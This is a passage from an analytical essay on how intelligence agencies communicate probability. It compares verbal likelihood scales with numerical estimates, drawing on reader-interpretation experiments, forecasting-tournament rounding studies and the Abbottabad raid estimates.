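Their measure is fairer to someone who only has to form a belief that the scale allows. But it also counts a reader as fully correct for taking "likely" to mean 56–58% when the analyst meant 79%. The original measure is better at detecting whether a reader knows how wide a range the term covers. Mandel and Irwin also discarded some faulty answers that Wintle and colleagues had repaired, so the change of formula may not explain the whole rise. The choice of measure matters little for the practical conclusion, because brackets did far better on every measure and the link to a table added at most nine points.

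That is awkward for the agencies, because they provide something similar, a table elsewhere in the document. Only 47% of the people who had the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight statements.

Mandel and Irwin also tested NATO's five-step scale on 1,202 people recruited online. Participants read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in a humanitarian crisis, in which an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die). Some read only the word, some only its numerical range, and some both. Among people who had just seen the full table, the overlap between their interpretations and the official range was 40% with the word alone, 75% with the range alone and 72% with both, so adding the word to the range did not improve their understanding of the probability.

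The people who saw only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", with a median answer of about 50% for both. More than a third of them answered within a percentage point of 50%, compared with fewer than a tenth in each of the other groups. Some may have chosen 50% to mean "I don't know". The sentence may also have prompted that answer, because it referred to *half* of the civilians and gave these readers no other number. The numerical formats still did better when the researchers removed the answers near 50%, so the odd wording does not explain all of their advantage.

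The bracketed range in "It is likely (55–80%) that they will attack next week" only defines the word "likely", but a reader may suppose that the analyst has studied this attack and arrived at 55 to 80%. Mandel and Irwin imagine an analyst whose own range is 75–85%, which spans two official terms. If that analyst writes "likely (55–80%)", the brackets will mislead the reader about both the probability and how precisely the analyst can judge it.

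### Why readers depart from the scale

Part of the explanation is that many readers do not look at the table, but even the participants in the Wintle experiment who opened it reached an overlap of only 44% by the stricter measure.

Habit is a more likely cause of disagreement between readers. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a diagram of twelve people connected to an insurgent group. Each connection was labelled with a probability term, and seven of the terms came from the British yardstick. The participants estimated how likely each person was to be a member. Four terms appeared twice, and participants gave the same figure both times in 84% of cases. But the highest and lowest estimates for a term were 64 percentage points apart on average. Estimates for "remote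 chance", which in Britain means about 5% at most, ranged from 5% to 65%.

The participants were not shown a scale, and English was not their first language, which may have widened the spread. They could also have copied their earlier answers, because the repeated terms were in the same diagram. People were less consistent in Irwin and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2022). Its first experiment had 481 participants, 41 of them intelligence analysts, and its second had 624. When other tasks came between the questions, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the laypeople gave inconsistent figures for "likely" and "unlikely", such as a best estimate outside their own range. This suggests that many people may not attach a stable number to a probability word.

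The number a reader attaches to a phrase also changes with context. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases but still vary as much as other people when the setting changes. They also note that readers respond to the severity of the event, so the same word can mean one thing for an infection and another for a death. Readers may choose a higher number for a terrible outcome because of its severity, or a lower one because they know such outcomes are rarer. Intelligence warnings are often about grave and rare events, so a reader's number for "unlikely" may depend partly on the event being described.

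The American scale places "unlikely" (20–45%) and "likely" (55–80%) symmetrically around 50%. In the Wintle experiment, readers' average estimates were also nearly symmetrical, at 29% and 73%, but readers agreed less about "unlikely". Their best estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". In Mandel and Irwin's reanalysis, 55% of best estimates for "unlikely" were inside the official range, compared with 71% for "likely". Wark's analysts had shown hardly any such gap, so professional experience may reduce it.

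Wintle and colleagues suggest that positive words make readers think of reasons why something will happen, while negative words make them think of it not happening, which is harder to picture. They cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities. An analyst who writes that there is "some possibility" a ceasefire will hold may therefore encourage a policy that the analyst would have discouraged by writing that this is "quite uncertain", and neither the scale nor the percentage would show the difference.

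Readers also misinterpret confidence ratings. An analyst's confidence should affect how wide a range the reader imagines around a probability, but Irwin and Mandel found that it had a greater effect on where the reader placed the estimate. Both analysts and laypeople made this mistake. Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as the American directive requires, may not be enough if readers recombine them. Most participants in both groups considered numbers more informative than words. Most laypeople also preferred to receive numbers, but the analysts were about evenly split.

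Very few participants in these studies were policymakers. Wark's 63 policy officers are the main exception, and Dhami and colleagues could not get access to any policymakers. Most participants also read isolated sentences and had nothing at stake. A minister usually sees a judgment along with the evidence for it, can question the briefer, and may have read the same agency's reports for years, all of which could bring the minister's interpretation closer to the analyst's meaning. Strong prior views could have the opposite effect, as in research on the climate reports, where people's ideology influenced the numbers they attached to the words. The experiments give good evidence that a word alone conveys a probability poorly, but they cannot establish how often a government has made a worse decision because of such a word.

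### "Realistic possibility"

The British term "realistic possibility" had the most variable estimates of any phrase in an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reports the results in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Participants estimated percentages for common phrases and compared phrases in pairs, which produced over 150,000 judgments. When they had to choose whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, they split almost evenly.

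The quiz participants were volunteers who presumably liked the subject, so they may not represent the public. But if even they cannot agree on what "realistic possibility" means, other readers are unlikely to. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, which suggests that people would struggle with ranges as narrow as 1–5% outside the Ho experiment too.

The Dutch figures show how an estimate can rise as readers pass it on. Suppose a British analyst puts the chance of an attack at 45% and, following the yardstick, calls it a "realistic possibility". The median Dutch participant took that phrase to mean 60%, so a reader who did the same would think an attack more likely than not. If that reader then summarized the report and used the yardstick correctly, 60% would become "likely", which the median participant took to mean 70%. A second reader who interpreted it that way would have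 a figure 25 points above the analyst's, although both writers had followed the official scale. If the analyst had added "40–50%" in brackets, the first reader would probably have stayed below even odds and not used "likely" in the summary.

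## Whether analysts should give numbers

Readers understand a probability better when they see it as a number, yet American and British agencies still tell their analysts to express it in words. The agencies' reasons mostly concern the quality of the evidence and how numbers affect the people who use them.

### The case for words

British analysts use verbal terms instead of figures such as 55%. PHIA's official reason is that figures could make a judgment seem "overly precise", because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. A weather service can count how often rain followed similar conditions, but an analyst who is asked whether a dictator will fall this year has no comparable record, and readers may mistake "55%" for the result of a calculation.

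*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) collects American statements of the same view. The NIC wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages on its major judgments in the 1970s, but in January 2015 it told analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages.

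Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted that analysts' judgments are precise enough to express as numbers. He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and thought that the analyst was relying on gut feeling in either case. According to Dhami, Canadian analysts also found it hard to work out a figure when they knew little about an event, and they feared that a figure would mislead readers.

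Opponents of numbers also worry that officials may trust them more than words. For example, a president who reads "80%" instead of "very likely" may order a raid too soon.

### The case for numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to show how a vague phrase can mislead. Nobody can know whether "30%" would have stopped the Bay of Pigs invasion, but Kennedy could not have mistaken it for good odds.

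Numbers also let an agency measure how accurate its analysts are. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommended that every analysis include "quantitative judgments" of probability, mainly because people learn from frequent and unambiguous feedback. If an analyst gives a leader a 90% chance of still being in power at year's end, the agency can record the outcome and, over many such forecasts, compare the analyst's probabilities with what happened. Kent's staff had lacked such figures when they tried to grade old Estimates. The council proposed a database of forecasts and an "Analytical Olympics" in which analysts would compete. It warned against using the scores to assign blame, since analysts who fear punishment may hedge.

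In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2020) concede that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them. They argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the faults of words are inherent. Their claim about words is a little too strong, because printing a numerical range beside the word removes much of the misunderstanding, although it cannot restore the detail the analyst gave up by choosing the word.

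Analysts' reluctance to use numbers is weak evidence that they cannot. Fischhoff (2011), in *Communicating About Analysis*, notes that people like to receive numbers but prefer to give words, which take less effort. He also reports that the probabilities people state usually fit their other beliefs. When those probabilities are wrong, it is because people were misinformed, not because they failed to translate their beliefs into numbers.

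Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use a thought experiment to answer the objection that numbers give false precision. Suppose an analyst can choose between two bets for the same prize. One wins if a foreign leader falls from power by the end of the year, and the other wins if a marble drawn at random from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. An analyst who prefers the urn must think the leader's chance of falling is 30% at most. The experimenter changes the mix of marbles until the analyst no longer cares which bet to take, and the share of red marbles is then the analyst's probability. Because this figure describes the analyst's belief, giving it is honest even if the evidence is poor.

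PHIA could accept all of this and still object that a reader who sees "55%" won't know that it is only a belief. Mandel and Irwin offer a possible answer. They suggest that agencies drop probability words and have analysts state their own numerical range, such as 60–80%, which would also show how precisely the analysts can judge the probability.

### What rounding costs

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the agencies chose their methods by the "common sense" of prestigious insiders rather than by systematic trials. But Lowenthal's doubt that 6-in-10 differs meaningfully from 7-in-10 can be tested. If such distinctions are meaningless, rounding forecasts should not make them less accurate.

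The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no event, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

If the event's real chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

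No forecaster can reduce *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects chance. The other term is the penalty for stating a probability other than *q*. If an analyst has good grounds for 58% and reports it, the expected score is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. If the analyst instead writes "likely" and the agency records the midpoint of the American band, 67.5%, the penalty is 0.095², or about 0.009, which makes the expected score about 4% worse.

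Friedman, Baker and colleagues applied this kind of rounding to 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. They averaged the scores within each question first, so that the many overlapping forecasts on one question would not count as independent evidence.

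They tried four sets of bands. The first was the official 2015 American scale, and the second divided the range into seven equal parts, like the NIC's earlier chart. The third used three equal bands to represent reports that give only a confidence level, and the fourth used two to represent reports that say only "we judge" or "we believe". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

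| Bands | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in teams | Superforecasters (top 2% each year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 US scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

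This evidence contradicts Lowenthal's doubt. Even the untrained volunteers lost some accuracy on the official scale, so their finer distinctions contained information. But the loss was less than 1% for everyone except the superforecasters. Analysts lose more accuracy through cruder practices, such as giving "high confidence" with no likelihood term, as the CIA and the FBI did for the judgment about Putin and Trump. An agency could avoid most of the loss by using the seven official terms every time.

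Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy more partly because their forecasts were more accurate to begin with. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 1% chance can expect a score of about 0.01. With seven equal bands, the lowest runs from 0 to 14%, so rounding to its midpoint turns 1% into about 7% and makes the expected score 38% worse. The lowest band on the 2015 scale has a midpoint of 3%, so rounding the same forecast makes the expected score only 4% worse.

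The study probably understates how much accuracy analysts lose by using words, because it assumes every reader takes "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. In the Wintle experiment, readers' best estimates for "likely" averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If readers like these receive the 58% judgment as "likely", the average penalty is 0.15² + 0.13², or about 0.039, more than four times the penalty from rounding alone.

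Rounding helped only when ordinary forecasters were nearly certain. Pulling their figures back toward the middle improved the median score slightly, and by 7.5% under a logarithmic rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the range. A question's region, topic and time horizon made little difference.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bands that caused no detectable loss of accuracy. This number averaged about six per question and was more than seven for 42% of the questions. For individual superforecasters it averaged 11.3. It was higher for people who had taken an hour of training or worked in a team. It was also higher for people who answered more questions, partly because small losses are easier to detect in a longer record. Education and numeracy did not predict the number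 once the researchers allowed for general accuracy. Kent's "poets" may therefore be as capable of using percentages as his "mathematicians", if they are willing to practice.

Whether this applies to intelligence work depends on the questions analysts face. The sponsors chose topics that matter to foreign policy, but each question had to have a clear answer before the tournament ended, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. The results therefore don't cover long-range questions, such as where China's navy will be in ten years.

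Agencies also have to judge present and past facts. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* gives the example of the 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its weapons program, a past event that nobody had enough information to prove. Friedman, Baker and colleagues expect analysts to make finer distinctions about such facts than about the future, because the future adds uncertainty. That is plausible for a visible fact such as the size of an army, but less so for a secret a government is trying to hide. The researchers had no data on either kind of fact.

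### Whether numbers do harm

Even informative numbers could do harm if they made officials reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested for this effect in 2015 with 407 national security officials in two military education programs, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

In one experiment, participants read about a possible hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw probabilities in words and others saw percentages. They rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, the participants who saw percentages should have supported the action more strongly.

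Percentages did not make officials more willing to act. Among the 208 officials who read all three stories, percentages made almost no difference to overall support for acting. The other 199 read only one version of the hostage story. Their support for acting averaged 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Members of the public were also more cautious when given numbers.

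The finding that numbers make officials more cautious therefore rests mostly on one story, and part of the effect may come from how the researchers translated words into numbers. They used 65% for "likely" and 35% for "unlikely", but readers in other experiments take "likely" to mean more than 65% and "unlikely" to mean less than 35%. In the hostage story, people who saw numbers may have thought the hostages were less likely to be there, and the raid more likely to hurt civilians, than people who saw words did. Those beliefs would make anyone more cautious. The experiment is still good evidence that numbers don't cause a large rush to action, at least when a report includes a warning, as both versions did, that the judgments are subjective and the information incomplete.

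The other experiment found that officials were less accurate with percentages than with words. Participants answered 35 questions about world affairs, 30 of them factual (whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, for example), using either percentages or seven probability terms. To compare the two groups, the researchers gave every answer the average figure for its term. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19.

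The size of this gap is uncertain because it depends on which probabilities the words are taken to mean. It shrank to 8% when the researchers used the 2015 American bands and to 6% when they used figures from earlier research on how people interpret the words. People may also avoid "remote" unless they mean something like 2%, which would make them look more careful than they are. The scoring also put the percentages into the same seven groups as the words, which removed any benefit from finer distinctions.

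The worst performers accounted for much of the problem. Among officials who scored better than the median, the researchers found no significant difference between words and numbers. Friedman and colleagues concluded that the results on balance favor numbers, but cautioned against calling them a "free lunch". They suspected that the problem would be smaller among trained analysts.

Later work supports the hope that training helps. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 estimates by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and were especially prone to believe things that were false. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined (Dartmouth, *Assessing Overconfidence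 Among National Security Officials*, 2025). Officials who overrate their knowledge on such questions would presumably also do so when they use words instead of numbers, and the overconfidence would then be harder to detect.

In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of a large body of Canadian intelligence forecasts. Friedman and colleagues describe the forecasts as surprisingly well calibrated, which means that events rated at, say, 70% happened about 70% of the time. When the analysts erred, they were generally underconfident, whereas the officials in the surveys were overconfident. The analysts were professionals writing about their own subjects, while the officials answered quick questions on everything from defense budgets to ceasefires.

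The National Research Council had already cited Canada as a real-world success with numerical probabilities. The Canadian record shows that an agency can score its forecasts and that professionals need not become overconfident when they use numbers. It cannot show that numbers improved the forecasts, because no similar group of analysts used only words.

### The odds at Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him numerical estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In the account that Friedman and Zeckhauser use, the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and decided that the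 odds were about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have combined the estimates. If someone draws a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which, and the chance of red is 40% in one and 80% in the other, the overall chance of red is 60%. An adviser who finds the 80% figure twice as credible as the 40% figure should say 67%. Giving equal weight to 40, 60, 80 and 95% produces 69%, well above Obama's figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have raised it further, because the lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to challenge the evidence. In a 2014 WUSF radio interview, Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

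The arithmetic is sound, but the weights are a matter of judgment. Without the Red Team, the average of the other three figures is 78%. Morell was more doubtful because he remembered the mistaken case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a president who shared that worry could reasonably lower every adviser's estimate. Averaging also works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. If two analysts both start at 5% for a coming attack, one might move to 30% after learning of secret arms imports, and the other to 40% after learning of unannounced air exercises. Someone who knew both facts should probably go above 40% rather than use the average of 35%.

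Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given Obama a single probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, and a statement of how much that estimate might change. Analysts might put the probability at 70% and think it unlikely to leave the range of 60 to 80% within a month, because they had exhausted their sources. Or they might start from the same 70% but see a 35% chance of confirming within the month that he was there and a 15% chance of ruling it out. The president would have much more reason to wait in the second case, but he could not learn that from a label such as "moderate confidence".

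The percentages showed Obama that his advisers disagreed, so he could ask why, though opponents of numbers can fairly point out that the briefing was still unclear. In 1951, the phrase "serious possibility" had hidden a similar split even from Kent's Board. Obama ordered the raid at what he considered even odds, so a figure of 69% might not have changed his decision. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome can't show whether 60% or 95% was the better estimate.

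### Four bands instead of seven

A former analyst has instead proposed replacing the seven probability bands in ICD 203 with four, including "possible" at 30–50%. The former analyst says that four bands would be easier to use, more often used and more accurate. The proposal appeared in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece published by The Cipher Brief while Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard was cutting her office's staff.

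The evidence is against the claim about accuracy. In the tournament, going from seven equal bands to three raised the average loss from about 2% to about 12%, and the loss with four would probably fall between those figures. The piece's complaint that analysts have to judge probability in steps of five percentage points misdescribes the scale. Its boundaries fall on multiples of five, but "likely" covers 25 points, so an analyst who can't decide between 60% and 75% can use it.

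The worry about "overprecision" has some support. Officials who used percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, and ordinary forecasters were sometimes more accurate after researchers rounded their most extreme figures. But these results come from comparing percentages with seven bands, and none of the studies compared seven bands with four.

The claim about use is harder to dismiss. The former analyst, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that only "a tiny percentage" followed the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's impression, not a count, and it is unclear what following the framework means, since an analyst who writes "likely" has used an official term. The piece also suggests how loosely people use these terms, since it describes an event as "likely, and more than probable", although ICD 203 gives those two words the same range.

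If the report is right, the tournament results make the official scale look better than it is, because the researchers assumed that everyone applied it correctly. A scale with four bands that analysts used could tell readers more than one with seven that they ignored. An agency could check whether analysts follow the scale by asking them for a private percentage each time they write a probability term and comparing the two. The result would also help an agency decide whether to use numbers, because analysts who find seven terms cumbersome may resist percentages even more. But the former analyst says that much of the best work happens in quick emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale rarely fits. "About 70%" would fit easily, and the customer would not need a table to understand it.
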